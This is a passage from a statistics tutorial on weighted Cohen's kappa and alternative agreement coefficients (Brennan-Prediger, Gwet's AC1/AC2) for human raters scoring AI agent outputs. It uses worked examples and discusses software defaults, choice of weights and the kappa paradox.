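scikit-learn does this by default. According to its documentation for version 1.9, if the user leaves out the argument called "labels", the function uses only the scores that appear at least once in either rater's list. The remedy is to pass the whole scale, for example labels=[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Stata also goes by position unless the user adds the option "absolute". Its manual includes 52 items rated from 1 to 4 on which neither rater gave a 3. Quadratic weighted kappa for these is 0.61 by position and 0.66 by value.

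The error can also make kappa too high. If one rater scores four outputs 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the other scores them 1, 4, 2 and 5, they are two points apart on two outputs, and kappa is 0.60. Counted by position, they are only one step apart on those outputs because neither rater used 3, and kappa is 0.80.

Only a gap in the middle of the scale causes the problem. If nobody gives a 1, the scores from 2 to 5 are still evenly spaced, so kappa is correct. The first set is also unaffected, because the raters used all five scores. A gap is most likely in a small batch, or when outputs either fail outright or nearly succeed.

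The "labels" argument in scikit-learn also selects which scores to include, so a list that stops at 4 silently drops every output that either rater gave a 5. In the first set, that removes 20 outputs and lowers kappa from 0.83 to 0.76. If the scores are words, the default order is alphabetical, which puts "good" between "fair" and "poor", so the list has to order them from worst to best.

Other programs fill in missing scores themselves. The Metrics R package's *Quadratic Weighted Kappa* function takes the lowest and highest possible rating and counts every whole number between them. *metrics Module*, by Madnani, Heilman and Blanchard, documents a similar kappa function in SKLL, a Python package from the testing organisation ETS. It also counts every whole number in the range, but it finds the range from the scores. An option in this function, off by default, treats scores one point apart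 as equal and reduces every larger difference by one. Turning it on would raise the first set's quadratic weighted kappa from 0.83 to 0.97, and a reader who did not know it was on would think the raters agreed almost perfectly.

RSMTool calculates the distance between two ratings from the scores themselves, but by default it excludes responses with a human score of 0. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, like the one Shi and colleagues used for coding work, this would remove every output that either rater judged inadequate.

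### Half-point scores

Some rubrics allow half-point scores such as 3.5, and averaging two raters' scores can also produce them, as when Xu and colleagues compared such averages with an automated judge's scores. The same definition applies. Scores of 3 and 3.5 differ by half a point, which adds 0.25 to the sum of squared differences. The shortcut formula also works directly on half-point scores.

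Software that calculates weights from the ratings' ranks rather than their values can get the weights wrong. Stata's manual mentions ratings of 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, which its default method numbers from 1 to 4, so the half-point from 1 to 1.5 counts as much as the full point from 0 to 1. The effect on kappa may be small. Suppose that in the first set rater 2 had given a single 3.5, to an output that actually received a 3 and a 4. On every other output with a 3 and a 4, the two ratings would then count as two steps apart, but kappa would be 0.82 using ranks and 0.83 using values.

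Doubling every score before the calculation avoids the problem. A scale from 1 to 5 in half-points becomes the whole numbers from 2 to 10, and the user can pass all nine to scikit-learn as labels. The observed and expected squared differences both become four times as large, so kappa doesn't change. Stata's "absolute" option accepts only whole numbers from 1 upwards, so if the original scale starts at 0, the user also has to add 1 to every doubled score. Adding 1 doesn't change kappa either.

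Rounding is riskier because it can change the difference between two scores. The function that Madnani and colleagues document first rounds all scores to whole numbers, and Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. A 3.5 and a 4.5 both become 4, so a one-point difference turns into a match, while a 2.5 and a 3.5 become 2 and 4, two points apart. RSMTool used this function until version 7.0, which replaced it with the shortcut formula. RSMTool's kappa values from before and after the change are comparable for whole-number scores but not for half-point scores.

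Results from Doewes and colleagues suggest that rounding scores can change quadratic weighted kappa. They trained models to predict either the average or the sum of two people's scores for student essays. With one type of model, kappa between the predictions and the target was 0.01 to 0.07 higher for the sum on all six essay tasks. The sum is twice the average, so if the model's predictions had also doubled, kappa should have been the same. Rounding to whole numbers would explain the gap, because it removes half-points from the averages but leaves the sums unchanged.

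## Why square the distance between two scores?

Squaring is only one way to give partial credit for near misses. On the first set, the three usual weightings produce quite different kappas. The penalties below are the weights before dividing by their maximum.

| Weights | Cost of a difference of 1, 2, 3 or 4 points | Observed cost per output | Cost expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
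| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Linear | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| Quadratic | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 0.53 | 3.04 | 0.83 |

The observed penalty hardly changes, because 41 of the 44 disagreements are of one point and have a penalty of 1 under every scheme. The penalty expected by chance nearly quadruples, because randomly paired scores are often far apart. Quadratic weights therefore give these raters more credit for avoiding large differences.

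Kappa usually rises from unweighted to linear to quadratic weighting, but not always. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) lists all three kappas for 31 teachers. Two observers rated each teacher on 35 items, using a four-point scale. The kappas rise in that order for 29 of the teachers. For one teacher all three are 1, and for another they fall from 0.36 to 0.33 to 0.30.

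### Large disagreements dominate

When one rater gives a 1 and the other a 5, the disagreement counts as much as 16 one-point differences with quadratic weights, and as much as four with linear weights. The earlier swap of rater 2's scores left four outputs with a 1 and a 5. It lowers quadratic kappa from 0.83 to 0.59 and linear kappa from 0.66 to 0.54. After the swap, those four outputs account for just over half of the squared disagreement but only a quarter of the linear disagreement.

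Squaring the distance gives large disagreements extra weight, which often suits agent outputs. Two raters who give a report a 4 and a 5 may differ over its polish. If they give it a 1 and a 5, one of them has probably missed a serious fault or misread the task, and a team would want to know.

The drawback of squaring is that kappa can depend on very few outputs. If rater 2 mistyped a 5 as a 1 for one of the ten outputs that both raters had scored 5, quadratic kappa would fall from 0.83 to 0.77, while linear kappa would fall only from 0.66 to 0.63. The widest differences are therefore worth checking against the raters' original files for such errors.

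### Three related correlations

Squaring the distances also links kappa to statistics already used for measurements. The shortcut formula, 2 × covariance / (variance 1 + variance 2 + (mean 1 − mean 2)²), is identical to the concordance correlation coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989 for comparing two sets of continuous measurements. If each output is plotted as a point, with rater 1's score on the horizontal axis and rater 2's on the vertical axis, matching scores lie on the diagonal. The concordance correlation is 1 only if every point lies on that diagonal.

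The more familiar Pearson correlation is 1 whenever the two raters' scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. Xie, Gadepalli and Cheetham (2017), in *Reformulation and Generalisation of the Cohen and Fleiss Kappas*, warn that a rater who is consistently stricter than another can therefore appear perfectly correlated with them. So can a rater who avoids the ends of the scale. Suppose rater 1 gives only 1s, 3s and 5s, with as many 1s as 5s, and rater 2 gives the same work 2s, 3s and 4s respectively. Pearson's correlation is 1, but quadratic kappa is 0.80.

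When the two raters have the same mean and the same variance, quadratic kappa equals Pearson's correlation. In the first set, the means and variances nearly match, and both coefficients are 0.826. If the means match but the variances do not, the gap depends on the ratio of the raters' standard deviations (the square roots of their variances). De Raadt and colleagues calculate that kappa is at most about 0.05 below Pearson's correlation when the ratio is 1.4, but can be 0.20 below when the ratio is 2, as in the example of the cautious rater.

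The intraclass correlation closest to quadratic kappa is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. The total also includes variance from the difference in severity between raters and from everything else. This share is therefore a measure of reliability as defined at the start. Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic kappa approaches it as the number of rated items grows. In 2004, Schuster rewrote kappa in terms of means, variances and covariance, which makes the connection easier to see. The covariance measures the variation that the two raters' scores have in common, which should come mainly from the outputs if the raters scored blind.

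In the first set, this intraclass correlation is 0.827, so about 83% of the variation in scores reflects differences between outputs. Quadratic kappa and the intraclass correlation can differ noticeably when there are few outputs. In the earlier example, where one rater scored three outputs 1, 2, 3 and the other scored them 2, 3, 4, quadratic kappa is 0.57 and the intraclass correlation is 0.67.

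Warrens (2014), in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa*, finds it odd that quadratic weights became standard solely because of this argument. He shows that other weights make weighted kappa exactly equal to Pearson's correlation, or to a different intraclass correlation, for any number of items. But those weights measure each score from its rater's own mean, which removes any difference in severity between the raters from the measured disagreement. A team that ships everything rated 4 or above needs to count that difference.

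### Are the steps equal?

Squared weights, like linear weights, treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. An ordinal scale does not guarantee that these steps are equal. If 1 to 4 describe degrees of flawed work and 5 means that the output could go to a client as it is, the step from 4 to 5 may well be larger than the others.

To test how much kappa depends on the numbers assigned to the scores, we can recode every 5 in the first set as a 6, which doubles the gap between the top two scores. Quadratic kappa falls only from 0.83 to 0.81, because the wider gap raises both the mean squared difference, from 0.53 to 0.85, and the value expected by chance, from 3.04 to 4.42.

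The change is larger when the disagreements are concentrated on one step. Suppose two raters match on 60 of 100 outputs, giving 3, 4 and 5 to 20 each. On the other 40, one rater gives a 4 and the other a 5, and each rater is higher half the time. Quadratic kappa is 0.64, and recoding 5 as 6 lowers it to 0.44. If the 40 disagreements were between 3 and 4 instead, kappa would still be 0.64 before recoding, but would rise to 0.83 after it. In a case like this, the result depends on a judgement about the spacing between the rubric's points, which can't be made from the scores alone.

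For ordinal data, Warrens suggests Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. It doesn't require deciding how far apart a 4 and a 5 are. Like Pearson's correlation, though, it can be 1 even when one rater is always stricter.

### High kappa without exact agreement

Graham and Jackson pointed out in 1993 that quadratic kappa can be high even when the raters rarely give the same score. Warrens repeated the objection and added others in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (2012).

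A constant severity difference shows how far this can go. Suppose rater 2 always scores exactly one point below rater 1. Subtracting a point from every score doesn't change how the scores vary, so both raters have the same variance, v, and their covariance is also v. Their means differ by 1, which gives

quadratic weighted kappa = 2v / (v + v + 1²) = 2v / (2v + 1)

With v = 1.5, about the same spread as in the first set, kappa is 0.75 even though the raters never agree exactly. With v = 0.5, kappa falls to 0.50 only because the outputs differ less from one another, since the raters behave the same way in both cases.

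The choice of weights can change kappa greatly. Suppose rater 1 gives each of the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 25 outputs, and rater 2 always scores one point lower. The variance of each rater's scores, v, is 1.25, and quadratic kappa is 0.71. Linear kappa is 0.33, and unweighted kappa is −0.23 because the raters never match, while random scoring would have produced some matches.

Even a kappa of 0.71 understates how well the raters agree on the ranking of outputs. But it overstates how well they agree on which outputs pass when the pass mark is 4, since rater 1 passes 50 outputs and rater 2 passes 25. Reporting exact agreement and both raters' means next to kappa would make the problem clear.

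### Longer scales

Another objection is that quadratic kappa depends on the number of possible scores. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found that it can be expected to rise with the number of categories under a broad range of conditions, while linear kappa appears less sensitive. Correspondingly, merging scores in the first set lowers quadratic kappa. The three-point scale below combines 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, and the two-point scale separates 4 and 5 from the rest.

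| Scale | Unweighted kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Three points | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Two points | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With two categories, raters who disagree are always the same distance apart, so the three kappas are always equal. On a longer scale, raters have more chances to differ by one point, which lowers unweighted kappa. But one point is also a smaller fraction of the full range, and quadratic kappa squares that fraction, making it smaller still. The patients' health ratings in *Measurement in Health and Disease* show the same pattern, though less strongly. Reducing their four categories to two raises unweighted kappa but lowers quadratic kappa from 0.35 to 0.31.

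The essay-scoring experiment by Doewes and colleagues, described earlier, is also relevant to scale length. They trained models to predict the average, the sum or the higher of two people's scores. The sum has the longest scale. The table shows their results for one type of model, averaged across the six essay tasks.

| Kappa between model and target | Higher score | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
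| Quadratic | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Linear | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Unweighted | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

On one task, using the same essays and human scores, quadratic kappa was 0.68 when the two human scores were combined by taking the higher or the average, but 0.70 when they were added. Automated essay scoring often uses 0.70 as the minimum for accepting a model, so adding the scores would have changed the decision. Rounding may explain part of the difference.

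Quadratic kappas from scales of different lengths are hard to compare. A team that moves from a three-point rubric to a five-point one should expect a somewhat higher kappa even if its raters judge no better than before. Doewes and colleagues favour linear weights for this reason, but note that switching to them would mean replacing any minimum acceptable value set for quadratic kappa.

### Agreement on the middle score

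Warrens also proved that agreement on the middle score has no effect on quadratic kappa when the scale has an odd number of scores and one rater uses it symmetrically (on a five-point scale, giving as many 1s as 5s and as many 2s as 4s). His example has three tables on a three-point scale that differ only in how often both raters chose the middle category: 0, 21 or 71 times. Exact agreement rises from 45% to 68% to 84%, and linear kappa from 0.34 to 0.48 to 0.54, but quadratic kappa is 0.50 in all three tables.

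When one rater's scores are symmetric around the middle score, extra matches on that score don't change quadratic weighted kappa. Each match adds nothing to the total squared difference between the raters or to the total squared distance of their scores from the middle, which, given that symmetry, determines the squared difference expected by chance. As the number of outputs grows, both averages shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same.

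The first set is close enough to symmetric to show nearly the same effect. If the two raters scored another 100 outputs and both gave every one a 3, exact agreement would rise from 56% to 78%, unweighted kappa from 0.44 to 0.61, and linear kappa from 0.66 to 0.72, but quadratic kappa would stay at 0.83.

This is a defect for a team that wants to know how often its raters agree. It is less of a problem if the team uses kappa to measure reliability, because the extra outputs all have middling scores and so reduce the spread of the scores as well as the disagreement.

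In the most extreme of Warrens's examples, two raters agree exactly on 34 of 60 items on a five-point scale, yet quadratic kappa is 0, compared with 0.40 for unweighted kappa and 0.26 for linear kappa. Of the 34 matches, 22 are on the middle score. Of the 14 items that rater 1 placed at one end of the scale, rater 2 placed five at the same end and five at the opposite end. These raters can recognise an average item but cannot agree on whether an unusual one is very good or very bad. A quadratic kappa of 0 is a reasonable warning about such scores, as long as the 57% exact agreement appears beside it.

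### The case for linear weights

On a five-point scale, linear kappa is a weighted average of four two-category kappas, one for each place the scale can be cut into a pass and a fail. Each is weighted in proportion to how often the raters would disagree at that cut by chance. Warrens (2011) shows this in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, building on a proof by Vanbelle and Albert.

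| Lowest passing score in the first set | Outputs on which the raters disagree | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 21.12 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 13 | 43.16 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 16 | 48.40 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 25.50 | 0.61 |
| **All four cuts** | 47 | 138.18 | 0.66 |

The raters fall on opposite sides of one cut for each point between their scores, so the disagreements in the table add up to 47, the total distance in points between the raters' scores. Linear kappa summarises how well the raters would agree if someone later turned the scores into a pass or a fail at a cut that hasn't been chosen yet.

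The separate cuts can also show where a rubric is weak. In Warrens's example, two pathologists sorted 118 tissue slides into five stages, from negative to invasive cancer. Linear kappa is 0.65, but the kappas at the four cuts range from 0.46 to 0.78. The lowest is at the boundary between cancer confined to the surface layer and cancer that has begun to invade. One pathologist placed 24% of the slides beyond that boundary, and the other fewer than 9%.

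Warrens recommends linear kappa over quadratic kappa for reporting a single figure for an ordinal scale, because linear kappa depends less on the number of points on the scale and responds to agreement on the middle score.

### How much the choice matters in practice

de Raadt and colleagues compared the three kappas with four correlations: Pearson's, Spearman's, Kendall's (which uses only the order of the scores) and an intraclass correlation that leaves out severity differences. They used simulated scores, the ratings of the 31 teachers, and all 21 possible pairings of seven pathologists who had classified the same 118 slides. Two coefficients led to the same conclusion, by their definition, if they differed by no more than 0.10.

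| Coefficients compared | Same conclusion, 21 pairs of pathologists | Same conclusion, 31 teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic kappa and Pearson's correlation | 15 | 27 |
| Quadratic and linear kappa | 0 | 11 |
| Linear kappa and Pearson's correlation | 0 | 6 |
| Unweighted and linear kappa | 0 | 21 |

Quadratic kappa behaves much like a correlation, as Graham and Jackson complained, while linear and unweighted kappa are usually much lower. But the choice of kappa hardly affects the ranking of the pathologist pairs. Across the 21 pairs, quadratic kappa has a correlation of 0.98 with linear kappa and 0.95 with unweighted kappa. A team comparing several pairs of raters on the same outputs would probably identify the same weak pairs with any of the three. The choice matters most when the team compares a single kappa with a fixed minimum or with someone else's result.

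Based on these results, de Raadt and colleagues recommend unweighted kappa when only exact matches matter, and Pearson's correlation when the size of a disagreement matters too. Pearson's correlation is easy to calculate and, in their view, basically unchallenged, unlike weighted kappa. But the cases where it differs from quadratic kappa are often the ones a team needs to notice. For two of the pathologists, Pearson's correlation is 0.57 and quadratic kappa is 0.40. On average, one of them rates almost a full category higher than the other (2.65 versus 1.76).

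### Choosing the weights before scoring

The right weights depend on how the scores will be used. Quadratic weights suit a team that will average scores to compare agents, because the random error in an average depends on the variance of the scores, which is computed from squared distances. They also suit work in which one large disagreement is far more worrying than several small ones. Linear weights are better if people will later set pass marks at different points, or if the team must compare rubrics with different numbers of possible scores. If the pass mark is already fixed, kappa calculated on the pass/fail results measures the relevant agreement directly. Unweighted kappa is appropriate when each score triggers a different action, such as shipping an output, sending it back for repair or discarding it, and all mismatches are equally bad.

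A team should record its choice of weighting before anyone scores an output. Otherwise it could calculate all three kappas for the first set and publish 0.83 as "weighted kappa", or 0.44 to argue that human scores are unreliable. Each figure would be correct, but they would get quite different verbal labels on the common scales for interpreting kappa.

A report of weighted kappa should name the weights next to the value, which the study of coding agents' reports did not do. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether to compare the value with other studies' linear or quadratic kappas. If the agreement table is published, readers can calculate kappa with whichever weights they prefer.

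## Why can kappa be low when raters rarely differ by more than a point?

Quadratic weighted kappa compares the raters' differences with those that chance would produce. If all the scores lie close together, chance produces only small differences, so even raters who almost never differ by more than a point can have a low kappa.

The second set of invented scores shows this. Two raters again scored 100 agent outputs from 1 to 5, but these outputs came from a more capable agent, and neither rater gave a score below 3.

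| Rater 1 ↓ / Rater 2 → | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| **4** | 9 | 40 | 12 | 61 |
| **5** | 1 | 12 | 12 | 25 |
| **Total** | 14 | 60 | 26 | 100 |

The raters match on 56 outputs, differ by one point on 41 and differ by two points on three. These counts are the same as in the first set, but the kappas are far lower.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
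| Exact agreement | 56% | 56% |
| Within-one agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Mean squared difference | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mean squared difference expected by chance | 3.04 | 0.76 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Linear kappa | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.44 | 0.20 |

In the shortcut formula, the 0.76 is the sum of the two raters' variances and the squared difference between their means. The variances are 0.378 and 0.386, about a quarter of those in the first set. The means are 4.11 and 4.12, so their squared difference adds almost nothing. The total is 0.764, and kappa is 1 − 0.53/0.764 = 0.31.

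### How much the outputs differ

The variance in each rater's scores comes from real differences between outputs and from the rater's errors. If the two raters are equally accurate and err independently, errors account for half of the mean squared difference, 0.265, and differences between outputs account for the rest of each rater's variance.

| Variance of one rater's scores | First set | Second set |
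|---|---|---|
| From differences between outputs | 1.25 | 0.12 |
| From the rater's errors | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| Share from differences between outputs | 83% | 31% |

The raters' errors are as large as before, typically about half a point (the square root of 0.265). In the first set, the outputs typically differ from their average by 1.1 points, so an error of half a point rarely hides which of two outputs is better. In the second set, they typically differ from their average by only 0.3 points, which is less than the raters' typical error.

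Suppose a team compares the outputs that rater 1 scored 5 with those that rater 1 scored 3. In the first set, rater 2's averages for these two groups are 4.60 and 3.04, a gap of 1.56 points compared with rater 1's gap of 2. In the second set, rater 2's averages are 4.44 and 3.86, a gap of only 0.58. Rater 1's scores in the second set still carry some information about the outputs, but most of the difference between the groups disappears when rater 2 scores them.

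The raters differ on 44 outputs in the second set. For kappa to reach 0.83, they could differ on only about 13, and never by more than a point.

### When agents get better

Kappa will probably fall when an agent improves, even if the raters and rubric stay the same. Suppose the agent behind the first set stops producing its weakest work, which removes the 38 outputs that either rater scored 1 or 2. Among the 62 that remain, exact agreement rises from 56% to 61% and within-one agreement from 97% to 98%, but quadratic kappa falls from 0.83 to 0.62. Published evaluations of agents contain similar cases. In *PsychAgent*, for example, the "Perception" scores were bunched at the top of the scale and had the lowest kappa between human raters.

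A few terrible outputs raise kappa. If the team adds five empty files to the second set and both raters give each a 1, quadratic kappa jumps from 0.31 to 0.69. With 20 empty files it reaches 0.87. The raters are no better at judging the original 100 outputs, and empty files are easy to score. Adding weaker outputs makes sense only if people will also use the scores for such outputs, for instance to compare a new agent with a much older one.

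How much a low kappa matters depends on what the team wants to do with the scores. One rater's scores are a poor guide for choosing the best ten of the 100 outputs in the second set, or for training another model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They are more useful for comparing the average quality of two agents, because errors partly cancel in an average. The second set gives a more precise average than the first, despite its much lower kappa. The standard error of an average of 100 scores, which measures how much it would typically differ from the long-run average, is 0.06 points with scores like those in the second set and 0.12 with scores like those in the first.

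But better agents also tend to have closer scores, and a gap of 0.1 points is hard to detect with either set. Harder tasks may spread the scores out again. A rubric with more scores at the top of the scale could also help, but only if raters can reliably tell those scores apart.

### The kappa paradox

High agreement with low kappa is often called the kappa paradox. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described it in *High agreement but low Kappa*, along with a second paradox about raters who use the categories in different proportions.

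*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* illustrates the first paradox with two examples in which two rheumatologists check 46 radiographs for signs that a disease has progressed. They agree on 38 radiographs (83%) in both examples. Kappa is 0.63 when they see progression in 37% of the radiographs on average, but only about 0.45 when they see it in 80%. The two pairs of readings are equally good for a doctor who wants to know how often a colleague would give the same answer.

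The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 outputs, passing 60 and failing ten. If each rater passes a different 15 of the remaining 30, kappa is 0.20. If rater 1 passes all 30 and rater 2 fails them all, kappa rises to 0.29, because raters with such different pass rates would agree less often by chance. Hoehler replied in 2000 that this comparison holds agreement fixed, but in practice a rater who becomes stricter than a colleague usually also agrees with them less often, which lowers kappa.

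Defenders of kappa reply to the first paradox that kappa is working as intended. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* (Zwick, 1986) made part of this defence before the criticism appeared. It compared Cohen's kappa with Scott's pi and S, and recommended first testing whether the two raters use the categories in the same proportions. If they don't, agreement is already poor. If they do, Zwick recommended pi, which also falls when most scores are the same. The raters in the second set use the categories in nearly identical proportions, and their quadratic pi is 0.31, the same as their kappa.

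Werner Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence (how common each category is) is not a defect. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, explain why an agreement rate means little without knowing the prevalence. For example, if two raters each pass 90% of the items, they must agree on at least 80%, because each fails only 10% and they can disagree on at most 20%.

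The rare category is often the one that matters most. Suppose two raters each flag five of 100 outputs as unsafe, with no output flagged by both. They agree on 90 outputs, but kappa is −0.05. The low kappa is a useful warning that the raters disagree about which outputs are unsafe.

Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradox is a good reason not to read a low kappa as frequent disagreement. But kappa's defenders are right that frequent agreement does not show that raters can tell outputs apart, and kappa was designed to detect whether they can. The cause of a low kappa can't be determined from its value alone. A kappa of 0.31 can result from careless rating of varied outputs or careful rating of outputs that are nearly alike.

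### Five essays out of a thousand

Doewes and colleagues give an extreme example in which two raters score 1,000 essays and both give 995 of them a 9. They report 99.8% agreement, but the scores they list differ on four essays, so agreement is actually 99.6%. Quadratic kappa is 0.49, well below the 0.70 that automated essay scoring often requires.

The 995 matching 9s add nothing to the squared disagreement and almost nothing to the spread, so kappa depends on the other five essays. The raters match on one of these and are one, two, three and three points apart on the others. One essay received a 9 from the first rater and a 6 from the second. If the second rater had also given it a 9, kappa would be 0.61. Although the sample has a thousand double-scored essays, it contains very little information about whether the raters can recognise weaker work. Doewes and colleagues recommend considering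 percentage agreement and kappa together.

They also rearranged a real agreement table to show that kappa depends on which scores the matches fall on. The table compared a model's scores for student essays with people's scores, on a scale from 0 to 3. Exact agreement was 66% and quadratic kappa was 0.77. When they moved matches from other scores to a score of 1, without changing the number of matches or any of the disagreements, kappa fell to 0.60. They then swapped two entries on the diagonal, 1,000 and 5, which moved the large group of matches to the end of the scale, and kappa rose to 0.86. A team that required a kappa of at least 0.70 would accept the model based on the first and third tables but reject it based on the second, even though exact agreement was the same in all three.

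The spread of the scores explains this behaviour, which Doewes and colleagues call unpredictable. Matches near the average reduce the spread, while a large group of matches at one end, far from the other scores, increases it. In the second set, too, if there were 40 matches on a score of 3 and four on a score of 4, instead of the reverse, quadratic kappa would double from 0.31 to 0.62, while exact agreement, within-one agreement and the mean squared difference would stay the same.

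### When most outputs fail

Scores can also bunch at the bottom. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the tests in *TraceDance* from recorded sessions in which an agent had behaved badly, for instance by retrying a failed job without reading the error log. Another model receives the record up to that point and writes the next turn. Two people graded 84 of these responses from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass, without knowing which model wrote them or how the automated judges had scored them.

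The annotators gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 81.0% of the responses, but kappa was only 0.31. People passed 16.7% of responses, so a rater who failed every response without reading it would have matched the human verdicts 83.3% of the time, more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

The published percentages imply that both annotators failed 62 responses, both passed six, and they split on 16. They agreed on only six of the 22 responses that at least one of them passed. A developer collecting examples of good behaviour would have reason to worry about that, however well the annotators agree on failures.

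If half the responses had passed, the same 81.0% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.62. But the rarity of passes only partly explains the low kappa. On the full scale, the annotators' scores were within a point for just 72.6% of the responses, so they often disagreed substantially, unlike the raters in the second set. Annotators also complained about the rubrics, most often about unclear boundaries between neighbouring scores. Min and colleagues report the agreement, the pass rate and kappa together, so readers can see both the rarity of passes and the disagreement between annotators.

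### Assuming that every score is equally likely

One way to avoid the paradox is to use a chance baseline that doesn't depend on the scores the raters gave. The Brennan-Prediger coefficient, named after a 1981 paper, does this. Without weights it is the same as S. With quadratic weights, it compares the mean squared difference with the value for two people who pick scores evenly at random. On a scale from 1 to 5 that value is always 4, so for both sets the coefficient is

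1 − 0.53 / 4 = 0.87

The coefficient depends only on the mean squared difference between the two raters' scores and the length of the scale. It can therefore be the same whether the raters separate good outputs from bad ones or give nearly everything a 4.

The Brennan-Prediger coefficient can be high even when scores are paired at random. If rater 2's scores in the second set were randomly reassigned to the outputs, the mean squared difference would average 0.76, and the coefficient would be 1 − 0.76/4 = 0.81, only slightly below the actual 0.87. In the first set, the same shuffling would reduce the coefficient to 0.24.

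The program also has to use the right number of possible scores. If it counts only the three that occur in the second set, the baseline drops from 4 to 1.33 and the coefficient from 0.87 to 0.60. When given raw ratings, irrCAC, an R package that calculates this coefficient and several others, prints the categories it used, so a user can check that they include 1 and 2.

### Gwet's AC2

The best-known alternatives to kappa are the statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1, for unordered categories, and AC2, for ordered ones. "Constructing Agreement Coefficients," another chapter of Gwet's handbook, argues that raters classify easy, "textbook" cases with little error and guess only on hard ones, so only hard cases can produce agreement by chance. Kappa estimates chance agreement as if every score were unrelated to the other rater's, and Gwet thinks this corrects far too much.

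Nobody can observe which scores were guesses, so Gwet estimates the share of guesswork from how evenly the raters use the scale. The estimate reaches its maximum of 1 when all scores are equally common, because pure guessing would produce that pattern. It is 0 when every item gets the same score, because the chapter argues that the raters then "must know what they are doing".

Cheetham, a computer scientist, describes AC2 as the Brennan-Prediger coefficient with its chance term scaled by how uniform the scores are. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, the calculation is

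share of guesswork = (1 − sum of squared score shares) / (1 − 1/5)

chance agreement = 0.75 × share of guesswork

AC2 = (observed weighted agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score's share is the proportion of both raters' ratings that gave that score. The 0.75 is the weighted agreement between two people who pick scores evenly at random. Observed weighted agreement is 96.7% in both sets because it depends only on the mean squared difference, which is the same in both. In the first set, the estimated share of guesswork is 0.98, chance agreement is 0.73 and AC2 is 0.88. In the second set, most scores are 4s, so the estimated share of guesswork is 0.69. Chance agreement therefore drops to 0.52 and AC2 rises to 0.93.

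So AC2 ranks the two sets in the opposite order from kappa. The table also shows each coefficient's average value if rater 2's scores were shuffled.

| Coefficient, with quadratic weights | First set | First set, shuffled | Second set | Second set, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Brennan-Prediger | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| AC2 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

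An AC2 of 0.93 sounds excellent, but scores with no connection to the outputs would get 0.90.

Bunched scores sometimes show that raters are certain. If 95 of 100 programs run perfectly, two competent raters will give 95 top scores without guessing. But a rater who gives nearly everything a 4 to get through the queue produces the same pattern, and AC2 treats both cases as signs of certainty. Agreement figures are supposed to help a team find out whether its raters are competent, so it is risky to calculate them by assuming competence.

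An example in Gwet's chapter can be used to argue for or against kappa. Two clinicians sorted 100 patients with back pain into three types and agreed on 65. Kappa is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.53, a gap that Gwet attributes to kappa correcting too much for chance agreement. But 55 of the 65 matches are on the most common type. For one of the other types, one clinician picked 20 patients and the other picked 19, and they agreed on only four, about the 3.8 expected by chance. Kappa's low value reflects this poor agreement, which is easier to miss with AC1.

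Vach and Gerke object to AC1's formula. With two categories, its chance term is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of positive ratings. This is how often two independent raters with that share would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which is why it rises as the ratings become more lopsided.

In Vach and Gerke's most striking example, two raters each rate 90% of cases positive and never agree on a negative one. The raters agree on 80% of the cases, the minimum possible with those proportions. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76. Vach and Gerke analyse only AC1 in detail, but they note other researchers' reports that AC2 can also be high when the raters' scores are unrelated, as in the shuffled second set.

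Gwet tested AC1 on simulated raters and found that it came closer than kappa to the true level of agreement. Vach and Gerke reply that this was to be expected, because Gwet had defined the true level within the same theory of easy and hard cases that AC1 was derived from. AC1 estimates something meaningful if that theory describes the raters well, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether it does.

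Others favour these coefficients because they are more stable. Lambert, Holcomb and Bottoms, in *Examining the Inter-Rater Reliability of Evaluators Judging Teacher Performance*, compared 57 evaluators with a panel of experts. Each evaluator gave 50 ratings on a four-point scale. AC1 and the other alternatives, including one the researchers devised, varied less between evaluators than kappa did. This is useful if kappa's variation is mostly noise. But a coefficient that gave almost everyone a high value would also vary little, so stability alone doesn't show that a coefficient separates good raters from poor ones.

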